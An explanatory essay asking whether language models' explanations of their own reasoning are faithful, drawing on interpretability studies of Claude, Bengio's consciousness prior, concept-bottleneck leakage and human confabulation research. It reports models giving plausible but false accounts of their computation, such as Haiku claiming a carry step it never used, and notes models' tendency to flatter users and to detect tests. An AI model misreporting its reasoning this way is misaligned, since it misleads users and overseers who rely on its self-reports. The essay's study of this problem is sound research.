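# Can a neural network's verbal explanations be trusted as reports of its internal state?

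## What a true report of a network's internal state would require

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat systems such as Anthropic's Claude run on these models. If a user asks one how it reached an answer, it will almost always give a clear explanation. The model produces that explanation by the same process of prediction as the answer, and nothing about the process guarantees that the explanation describes the computation that led to the answer. Researchers have disagreed for about a decade over how often it does and how anyone could tell.

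### Layers, activations and what they can hold

The network first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which modifies the numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) divides the layers into attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron layers, which process the information at each position separately. The numbers a network computes at each layer are its activations. After the last layer, the network converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of a few hundred tokens takes a few hundred runs.

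A model explains an earlier answer the same way it produced that answer, by predicting tokens, but its input now includes the question and the answer. Its attention layers can also use activations from those earlier positions, which may carry some information about how the model arrived at the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the explanation uses that information.

A single number in the list means little by itself, because one artificial neuron usually has several unrelated functions. Patterns across many numbers are more informative. To find these patterns in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a "replacement model" that imitates the original with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. Given the prompt "Fact: the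 capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin", and features for Texas become active while it computes the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Researchers have also found plans in a model's internal state. When Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers injected a different planned word into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found planning features in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their tool missed the features.

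Activations can be said to hold an internal high-level state, such as a concept, a plan or a judgement, if they contain a pattern that people can label and changing that pattern changes the output in the way the label predicts. The second condition matters more, because anyone can attach a label to a pattern.

### Four kinds of verbal explanation

People use "explanation" for four sorts of text that stand in quite different relations to the activations.

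Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, comes before the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, puts it as two steps. The model samples reasoning $r$ from the question $x$, and then samples the answer $\hat{y}$ from both:

$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$$

The reasoning is therefore an input to the answer and can influence it, but does not have to. A network can compute an answer early and then generate reasoning that leads to it.

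When someone asks for an explanation afterwards, the order flips. The model samples the answer first and then an explanation $z$:

$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, \hat{y})$$

An explanation $z$ written after the answer cannot have influenced it. Writing $z$ also requires no knowledge of the network's computation, since a person who saw only the question and the answer could write a plausible explanation too.

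A direct question about an inner state ("how sure are you?", "is there a word on your mind?") is about a condition of the network, and there may be no output to justify. The right answer is hard to know. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addresses this problem by creating a known state. The experimenter adds the vector for a known concept to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything.

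The remaining kind comes from a second network. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapt one copy of a model into an activation verbaliser, which takes an activation $h$ and writes a description $d$. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation as $\hat{h}$. The researchers train the pair together to make the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small, and on this measure the finished systems recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations. A verbaliser's description is not a self-report, even when the verbaliser is nearly identical to the network it describes. The two can be that similar in *Activation Oracles* and its successors, which train a model to answer free-form questions about activations. *Confidence and Calibration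 of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses a single chat model both to produce the activations and to answer questions about them, changing only a small set of add-on weights.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their verbaliser on the same couplet in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the descriptions at the line break again mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, edited a few related words, turned both versions back into activations and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed about half the time, so the description was at least partly accurate. The method's descriptions can also contain confabulations, which are confident false statements made without awareness that they are false. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, gives the example of a description quoting the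 phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had read.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as the training target. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but the description can still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a nickname can pick out a person without describing them. They apply this objection to the finding that Claude internally judges some situations to be tests. Making a prompt more realistic lowers the verbaliser's reading of "this is a test", as expected if the finding is correct, but the same would happen if the state merely registered that a prompt looked artificial. The objection seems right to me, though limited.

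The rabbit result still stands, because the edit in that experiment changed what the model went on to write. The systems in *Activation Oracles* (2025) face a related problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can train these systems only on questions whose answers they already know, and that nobody has verified answers about a model's unspoken judgements.

### Plausible, accurate, grounded, faithful

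An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating plausibility from whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its output.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and, when asked why, writes that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. This explanation is plausible but false, because the decision depended on the applicant's postcode. The model would still reject the application if the debts were cleared, but would approve it if the postcode were changed.

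A report is accurate if it matches the state or behaviour it describes, even if the model produced it without inspecting either. Suppose the bank trains its model to end every decision with "I relied mainly on income". The sentence will be true when the decision did depend mainly on income, but the model will produce the same sentence when the decision depended on the postcode. In a real example from Lindsey, a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

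The stock sentence lacks grounding. A report is grounded if the state it describes causes it, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A report can also be grounded but inaccurate. If a model wrote "I am certain" whenever its activations encoded doubt, and "I am doubtful" whenever they encoded certainty, its reports would track its state perfectly but always be wrong. A faithful report is both accurate and grounded, although Jacovi and Goldberg, like Sun, define "faithful" by accuracy alone.

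People cannot tell whether an explanation describes the model accurately just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. Showing that an explanation is useful does not show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of the reasons, may be worse off than a judge who sees no account at all.

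They also warn against requiring perfect faithfulness, because any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of report is for a given model, task and range of inputs. This requires evidence about the state that does not come from the report, and preferably a way to alter the state and check whether the report changes accordingly.

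### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Researchers have much of that evidence for one small sum. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which features contributed to its answer, 95. Haiku computed the sum along parallel paths.

One path worked with approximate values. Features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that fed a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path worked only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 9 fed a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that fed a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision. The model then combined the results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

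The middle step in each path works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for having one. Before its threshold, a feature's response is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, plus a constant. Write it as $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

For the feature to be active for both 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left must be positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are not 5. The network therefore can't compute a feature that is active exactly when the sum is 5 from the two numbers in a single step, and needs an intermediate step.

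To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activity of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the feature for the final 6 made the model answer 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the feature for the final 9 gave 91, though the same logic would give 92, and they advise against reading too much into the exact digits. The answer 98 also fits schoolbook addition, since 39 + 59 = 98. A more telling result is that suppressing the last-digit path left the "near 92" features mostly intact, whereas in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones.

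Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the same sum in conversation, requesting a one-word answer, and it again produced 95. When asked to explain briefly how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced this answer too and found the same features as before, so the change of wording had not switched the model to a different method.

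The reply is plausible because it is what a schoolteacher would write. It is also partly correct, since the network did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. But the traced paths contain no carried 1, and the reply omits the estimate of "near 92", on which the answer partly depended. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text. It learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its weights, a process that did not require it to use the textbook method.

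That makes the reply a post-hoc rationalisation, an explanation that makes an output look reasonable whatever process produced it. A faithful self-report would have mentioned a rough estimate and a last digit, and it would have changed if the process changed. To test this, one could reverse the feature for the final 6, let the model answer 98, and ask again how it got the answer. If the report still gave 6 plus 9, it would be describing the question rather than the computation. A mention of two nines would be some evidence of grounding.

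The case has limits as evidence. The tracing method does not explain why attention layers move the information they do, and it leaves part of the computation unaccounted for, which could in principle include a carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists and make no claim about how common it is.

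Opinions differ on how far this lesson extends. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2017 that building a network around a small "conscious state" would make it easier to put the network's thinking into words. Sceptics treat the example of the carried 1 as typical and hold that networks compose verbal explanations to sound right, whatever happened inside. A third view is that some reports about some states can be trusted, but only after someone has tested them against the states they describe.

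## The case for a narrow conscious state that can be put into words

*The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) is mainly about how networks should represent the world. Near the end, Bengio adds the hope that they might also explain themselves, as a side benefit. In machine learning, a prior is an assumption that makes training favour some solutions over others. Bengio assumes that a handful of concepts, selected from everything a network represents at a given moment, should be enough to make a useful statement or guide an action. He calls this handful the conscious state. By "conscious" he means available for verbal report, reasoning and the control of behaviour, and he explicitly leaves subjective experience aside.

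### From full state to sentence

The 2017 version has four equations. They describe an agent that receives an observation $s_t$ at each time step $t$. A recurrent network, which carries its state forward from one step to the next, combines the observation with its own previous state:

$$h_t = F(s_t, h_{t-1})$$

The result $h_t$ is the full state, a very long list of numbers that Bengio compares to the content of almost the whole brain. He wants training to "disentangle" it, so that a simple operation on $h_t$ can recover the value of any single factor, such as an object's position, and how uncertain that value is.

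A further network then selects a few factors:

$$c_t = C(h_t, c_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the conscious state. Attention selects its contents by scoring the elements of $h_t$ for relevance and passing on mainly those with high scores. The previous conscious state, $c_{t-1}$, supplies the context. Because $z_t$ is random noise, the same full state can lead to different thoughts, which Bengio sees as useful for exploring plans and interpretations.

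A thought can be a prediction, and the verifier network $V$ checks it later:

$$V(h_t, c_{t-k}) \in \mathbb{R}$$

The verifier takes a thought from $k$ steps ago and the present full state, and returns a number. That number could be the probability that the thought was true, given what the agent knows now.

Finally, another recurrent network turns the conscious state into words, taking into account the words so far:

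$$u_t = U(c_t, u_{t-1})$$

Bengio expects $U$ to be fairly simple, because a sentence mentions only a few things and attention has already cut the conscious state down to about that size. He also expects language to help shape the state. An agent that learns from a human teacher hears sentences that each pick out a few concepts. If training pushes the agent's conscious states to correspond to such sentences, the factors in $h_t$ are more likely to be things that a word or short phrase can name. Bengio concludes that his approach would "make it easier for a trained agent to communicate verbally its high-level state", which he offers as an answer to the common worry about getting explanations from deep networks.

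### A pile of blocks

One of Bengio's examples is predicting whether a pile of blocks will fall on or off a table. This is much easier than predicting exactly where each block will land, which even people find very hard. A network predicting every pixel of the final scene would have to account for a huge number of possible arrangements.

Bengio gives only the setting, so the details here are illustrative. Suppose $h_t$ holds ten factors: the number of blocks, the height of the pile, the direction it leans, its distance from the table's edge, the colour of the top block, the material of the blocks, the colour of the table, the lighting, the camera angle, and where the blocks will come to rest. The agent can observe the first nine now and has to predict the tenth.

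Attention selects two of them, so $c_t$ contains "lean: towards the edge" and "resting place: off the table, probability 0.9". $U$ turns these into the sentence "The pile is leaning towards the edge and will probably fall off the table." Two seconds later the blocks have landed and the full state includes their actual resting place. If they are on the floor, $V$ returns a high score for the earlier thought.

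$V$ can make that comparison only if it can identify which factor the earlier prediction was about. Bengio therefore suggests that each element of the conscious state should carry a name as well as a value. Without a name, a badly wrong prediction might be so unlike the later observation that the network could not match the two and learn from the error.

### The argument from sparse knowledge

Bengio revised the paper in December 2019. He tied the proposal to global workspace theory, a theory from cognitive neuroscience on which a few pieces of information become conscious when the brain selects them and makes them available to all its other processes. He also added a memory $m_t$, which stores past conscious states and helps determine the next one. The most important addition is a claim about the structure of knowledge, which he expresses with a factor graph:

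$$P(S) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(S_j)$$

$S$ is the set of all high-level variables, and $P(S)$ is the probability of a given combination of their values. Each factor $f_j$ depends only on a subset $S_j$ of the variables, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The graph is sparse if every subset is small. In the blocks example, one factor would link the lean, the distance from the edge and the resting place, and another would link the number of blocks to the height of the pile. The colour of the table would share no factor with any of these.

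Bengio adds that most factors should be strong, with some variables nearly determining the others. The rule "Piles that lean over an edge fall off" is both small and strong. He takes natural language as evidence that much high-level knowledge has this form, since sentences involve few words and a sentence that rules nothing out is not worth saying. Bengio's later paper with Anirudh Goyal, *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), explicitly links sparsity to the narrow state. In a sparse graph, only a few variables need updating together at each step of inference, so a narrow workspace is enough.

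This is a better argument than the one from 2017. A narrow channel might discard whatever matters most, but if high-level knowledge really comes in sentence-sized pieces, the channel loses little at any one step. Whether the knowledge comes in such pieces depends on the decision. The inference from Dallas to Texas to Austin splits into two short statements, but no sentence could fully account for a credit score that adds up two hundred weak cues. Bengio puts quick, intuitive knowledge outside the conscious part, such as knowing that a particular move in the board game Go is good, which he describes as difficult to verbalise. So even an agent built exactly to his plan would do many things it could not explain.

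Part of the argument also rests on a definition. In the 2019 version, Bengio defines the conscious aspects of human cognition as those that people can report in language, and he cites this definition when he argues that conscious states should translate easily into sentences. This is fair for people, but a network's conscious state is whatever $C$ selects, and calling it conscious does not ensure that words exist for it.

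### What the equations leave open

Bengio describes predictions and actions as derived from the sequence of conscious states, but he gives no equation for action, so an agent could act directly on the full state $h_t$ and still satisfy his equations. In those equations, the conscious state also has no influence on the full state, because $F$ takes only the new observation and the previous full state. This is also true of the 2019 equations, although the accompanying text describes conscious content as being broadcast to the rest of the system.

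Suppose the agent with the blocks also controls a gripper, which it should extend whenever the pile is about to fall. In its training scenes, piles with a red block on top nearly always fell. The agent might learn to extend the gripper when it detects red in $h_t$, while attention still selects the lean and $U$ still reports it. This agent satisfies every equation. Its sentence is accurate about $c_t$ and the pile, and $V$ gives it a high score when the pile falls, but the sentence is false as an explanation of why the gripper moved.

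The equations also contain no training term that makes the sentence $u_t$ accurately describe the conscious state $c_t$. $V$ compares the conscious state only with the world. Matching conscious states to a teacher's sentences would not ensure accuracy, because the agent could learn what people usually say about leaning piles, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned what people usually say about carrying the 1. In 2019 Bengio strengthened the proposal to a "direct two-way mapping" between conscious states and sentences, but he described it as pressure on the encoder $F$ and gave no formula. One natural formula would rebuild $c_t$ from the sentence and penalise the error, which is close to how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained natural language autoencoders.

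Bengio also acknowledges that he hasn't settled how to train attention. Accurate prediction can't be the only goal, he explains, because attention would settle on whatever is trivial to predict. The agent in the example could score perfectly by always attending to the colour of the table and predicting that it will stay the same. He suggests using the agent's reward, plus some pressure towards variety. The choice of reward matters for explanations because a reward for successful action would favour factors that help the agent act, whereas a reward from listeners who like clear explanations would favour factors that sound convincing.

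Bengio also concedes that a conscious state is generally richer than any sentence about it, since visual imagery is hard to put into words and the same sentence can mean different things in different contexts. This loss of information is the least serious of the problems for trust. "The pile is leaning towards the edge" is accurate even though it omits the angle, and the omission misleads only if the decision depended on the angle.

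Neither version of the paper reports an experiment. Bengio recommended starting with toy problems that involve no language, so that any good concepts an agent discovered could be attributed to the training method. He proposed comparing such agents with standard reinforcement learning systems, and in 2019 he suggested measuring how fast they learn and how well they handle unfamiliar situations. An agent could do well on these measures and still say false things about its own state.

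### Networks built to describe themselves

Others have since built parts of the proposal. *Neural Consciousness Flow* (2019) applied it to graphs. One layer computes over the full graph, and an attention mechanism selects a small subgraph to serve as the conscious thought. A person can inspect this subgraph, but it is not expressed in words.

Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, gave a small network something closer to speech. The network's task was to fill in hidden squares on a board. Each board had a uniform background with one or more patterned objects on it, and each object was a fixed arrangement of nine squares. They added a language network and ran the whole system in three passes:

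1. The main network fills in the partly hidden board, with no sentence available to it.
2. The language network reads the main network's final internal state and writes a sentence of 16 words, each from a vocabulary of 128 codes that have no meaning before training.
3. The main network receives a completely hidden board and the sentence, and has to reproduce the original board from the sentence alone.

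Training penalised errors in both reconstructions and encouraged the system to use few words. The system developed a code that people could read. For most of the features the researchers checked (which background, which object, where on the board), sentences about boards that shared the feature used the same word. The researchers also used the word patterns they had found to write sentences for more than 4,000 boards. In most cases the main network drew the intended board, even though about 15% of the words differed from those the system would have used. In a separate test of 500 edits, the word change that swapped one background for another generally had the same effect on boards with different objects.

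The editing experiments show that the network uses the meaning of the words, and they show this far better than a correlation would. But they show it only for the third pass, where the network has only the sentence to work from. In the first pass, the network fills in the board without a sentence. The sentence describes the finished board but plays no part in producing it, and Bengio's equations have the same gap.

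Another reason for doubt comes from Ferry and colleagues' study of a version of the network without the language part. Information about which object a square belonged to was strongest in the last attention layer. When they swapped that representation for another object's, the network filled in the square as though it belonged to the other object. Editing the same information at the final output stage had less effect, and the network's state there mostly encoded the individual squares. The language network takes its input from this final stage, so if the two versions work alike, it could be identifying the object afresh from the completed board, as an outside observer would. Swapping the object representation during the first pass and seeing whether the sentence changed would test this, but in their tests of the language system, the researchers edited the sentence instead.

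Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, supplied a version of the missing training term. They trained pairs of agents that could exchange only single tokens from a small set. Each agent saw its own private state but needed to know its partner's to succeed, and neither had any human language to imitate. The messages came to carry mainly the sender's own state, as Wu and Xiao had expected from the task's structure. A report can evidently become informative about its sender if another agent's success depends on it. However, the private state was a value assigned by the environment, which is much simpler than a plan or judgement formed by the network itself. The agents also shared a goal, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

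### Named concepts that carry unnamed information

In concept bottleneck models, the input can affect the prediction only through a narrow state. One network converts the input into scores for concepts that people have chosen and named, such as a bird's size and wing colour. A second network predicts the species from those scores alone, so the scores also serve as an explanation that the prediction depends on. If a narrow state with named parts were enough to produce accurate explanations of a prediction, these models should provide them.

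Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how concept learning models can fail. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score each remaining digit on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for which the correct answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to decide from the two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. The set had equal numbers of odd and even digits and the concepts were useless for the task, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

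The exact values of the scores carried the information. A concept score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so two digits that are both clearly not 4s still get slightly different scores. These differences reflect the digits' general shapes, which help indicate whether each digit is odd or even. Researchers call this leakage. Training the two networks together did not cause it here, because the first had finished training before the second began.

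Their other main experiment shows how leakage affects an explanation. They generated data from three independent yes/no concepts and labeled a case "positive" when at least two held. Then they trained a bottleneck model with scores for only two of the concepts. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

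The true yes/no values of two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, and the reason is simple to work out. There are eight equally likely combinations. In the four positive ones, the number of visible concepts that hold is 2, 2, 1 and 1, and in the four negative ones it is 1, 1, 0 and 0. A positive case with 2 beats every negative case. A positive case with 1 beats half of them and ties with the rest, which scores ¾. The average is

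$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = 0.875$$

The bottleneck model reached 0.999 by encoding the third concept in its scores for the other two, each of which predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Anyone reading the explanation would have seen only two concepts, with no sign that many of the cases depended on a third.

Several obvious remedies for leakage failed. Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare, unlabelled score to capture the missing concept, but it did not do so consistently. Concept representations that were forced to be uncorrelated could still predict one another in other ways. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) stresses that checking the accuracy of the concept scores does not help either, and proposes a direct measure of leakage. The measure starts with the concepts least related to the label, adds the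 others one at a time, and at each step compares how well the learned scores and the true concept values predict the label. If the learned scores predict it better, they are leaking.

Bengio's conscious state is open to the same problem. It is narrow because it holds few factors, but each factor has a value and an uncertainty, and a single number with enough decimal places can encode a lot of information. In the blocks example, a lean of 0.83 might mean "leaning, red block on top" and 0.84 "leaning, blue block on top". The gripper could then respond to the colour even if every action had to pass through $c_t$, and the sentence would still mention only the lean.

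Replacing the numbers with discrete words limits the leak but may not stop it. A sentence of 16 words from a vocabulary of 128 can carry up to 112 bits. Specifying one of ten backgrounds and one of ten objects in one of 36 positions takes only about 12 bits, so the language that Ferry and colleagues' network developed had ample capacity for information they didn't decode.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers have been too quick to treat leakage as a fault. The paper defines one form of it as a learned concept score $\hat{C}_i$ having more information about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ has:

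$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model without leakage will be poor at recognising reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still responds properly to correction. For example, a radiologist who tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs should get a better diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that training can make leakage benign by also penalising errors the model makes when all the concepts are set to their correct values.

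That is a good case for using such models, but correction tests only whether the named concepts influence the answer, and a reader of an explanation also needs to know whether anything else does. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users of a leaky model cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning, but replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The three-concept experiment suggests otherwise. A model limited to the true values of two concepts would make more mistakes, but all its answers would follow from those two concepts. The leaky model got nearly everything right, but its explanation left out the third concept. Designers who can't complete the list therefore have to choose between higher accuracy and a complete explanation.

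### Scientist AI

Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI systems meant to be safe by design. Its main proposal is Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early statement of the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, keeps much of the 2017 hope. It treats people's ability to understand why the system produces a given statement or decision as a core safety requirement, and it promises users a better grasp of the system's reasoning. The system is supposed to favour compact theories and express them as sparse causal models that people can read, which is recognisably the sparse factor graph of 2019.

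However, the role of language has changed since 2017, when the agent learned a conscious state of its own and a separate network translated that state into words. In Scientist AI, the variables are sentences from the start. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a Predictor that takes a statement in natural language as input and returns a probability. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explained that his team plans to convert ordinary training text into statements about properties of the world. The system could then handle properties it has never observed, because it can express them in the same language as those it has. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a network to report what it internally represents as true. According to the talk's title, the design doesn't require a solution to this problem.

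Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for this design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train the Predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement deserves given the data. They want the training process to ignore the effects of people acting on its predictions, so that the Predictor has no incentive to distort its answers. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the work as a response to the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes acquire goals without anyone noticing.

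Honesty in this sense concerns the world, whereas the 2017 claim concerned the agent's own state. Asked about the blocks, a successful Predictor might give "The pile will fall off the table" a probability of 0.93, and about 93% of the statements given that probability would be true. It could also give probabilities for statements about the lean and the distance from the edge, and link them in a readable causal theory. But because of leakage, the 0.93 may not have been computed from that theory. The data offer little help in checking this, since text written before a network existed contains nothing about its activations. Someone would still have to change the colour of the red block and ask again to find out whether the prediction came from the lean or the colour.

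## The case that verbal explanations are composed to sound right

The best-known evidence for the sceptical view comes from experiments in which psychologists influence people's behaviour and then ask them the reason for it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected experiments of this kind and added several of their own. People explained their behaviour fluently but seldom mentioned the influence.

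### Word pairs and a detergent

In one experiment, 81 psychology students memorised a list of word pairs. The researchers had chosen eight of the pairs so that each would later bring a particular word to mind. "Ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students think of "Tide", which is also an American brand of detergent. In a word association task, the students then had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, memorising the chosen pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%.

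The researchers asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When asked directly whether the pairs might have had an effect, about a third said yes. To check the accuracy of these answers, Nisbett and Wilson took each cue and divided the number of students who said it had influenced them by the estimated number it had influenced. If the reports were accurate, this ratio would be close to 100%. For the eight words, it ranged from 0 to 244%.

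The estimate applies only to the group, so it can't show which students explained their answers wrongly. If 20 in 100 students name Tide after seeing the cue and 10 in 100 do so without it, the cue accounts for about half of the 20 answers, but nobody can tell which half. A student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their subjects may often have been correct to think something else mattered more. They also admit to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence their subjects were no better than the subjects' reports.

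They propose that people answer a "why" question by judging what would plausibly cause such behaviour, using general beliefs about causes that they mostly learn from their culture. Familiarity with a brand is a plausible reason for naming it, unlike having memorised a word pair. In another study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and they preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody volunteered position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked.

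If this theory is right, someone who wasn't there but holds the same beliefs should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. Five details appeared in some versions but not others: that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the reader. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had never seen the application guessed how such details would affect their own ratings. The researchers calculated the real effects by comparing ratings across versions.

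| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three qualities, the readers' reports were nearly useless, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Each correlation covers only five details, so small differences mean little. Critics who reanalysed the data also dispute the interpretation, because they found evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes.

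Based on this result, Nisbett and Wilson require more than a correct report to show awareness. The person must give a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who know only the general situation.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, examined individual explanations instead of group averages. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this method as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had not chosen. The participant picked it up and explained the choice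 as if they had chosen it.

Two participants saw through the trick because of clumsy handling, which left 354 swapped trials. Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 (13%). Even counting suspicions they mentioned only in later interviews, they detected no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. When the researchers described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the swap.

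Raters who did not know which explanations came from trials in which the faces were swapped found them just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some explanations cited a feature that only the face in the participant's hand had, which can't have been the reason for choosing the other face. Others described the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a solemn face said they chose it for its smile. Many were too general to be specific to either face.

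Johansson and colleagues show that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made, and that a listener can't pick out such reasons by how they sound. Their results don't establish the more radical reading they mention, that confabulation is the norm and truthful reports need proving. People could have this ability and still describe their real choices from memory, as some of the explanations that fitted the original face suggest. It would be hard to dismiss the effect as carelessness or politeness, since *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that it persists when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

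### How a model could learn to explain without looking

Language models learn to explain from text in which people explain themselves. Suppose that text contains a question $x$, an answer $y$ and an explanation $z$, all written by a person. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log p(z \mid x, y)$$

The training loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the words a person wrote. Those words describe the person's thinking, or what the person believed about it. They can't describe the network's activations, so training doesn't reward the model for describing its own computation. A model can reach a low loss by learning which reasons usually accompany which questions and answers.

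Such knowledge is what Nisbett and Wilson call a causal theory. The job application study suggests that these theories are similar enough across people for observers to reproduce other people's reasons from a one-line description. If so, many of the explanations in the training text are guesses about what would plausibly cause such behaviour, and the model learns to imitate those guesses.

Developers usually train a model further on people's judgements of its replies. This does not solve the problem by itself, because the people judging see only the words and usually can't tell from them whether an explanation is true.

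Suppose a model comparing two similar job applicants tends to prefer whichever appears second in the prompt, much as the passers-by preferred the stockings on the right. Asked why, it writes that the second applicant has more relevant experience. Recruiters often give that reason and almost never mention the order in which they read the applications. The model could therefore write the sentence without using any information about how it made the choice. In a real case of this kind, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, but its traced computation contained no such step.

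If models work this way, their explanations will be accurate when the real cause is the one people would expect, and wrong when the cause is something odd, such as the order of the applications.

### Separation and flattery

In the July 2026 opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues call models' explanations of their own decisions highly plausible but "questionably faithful", where "faithful" means accurate. They doubt these explanations because models lack access to the process that generates their outputs, nothing separates deciding from explaining, and models tend to please the user.

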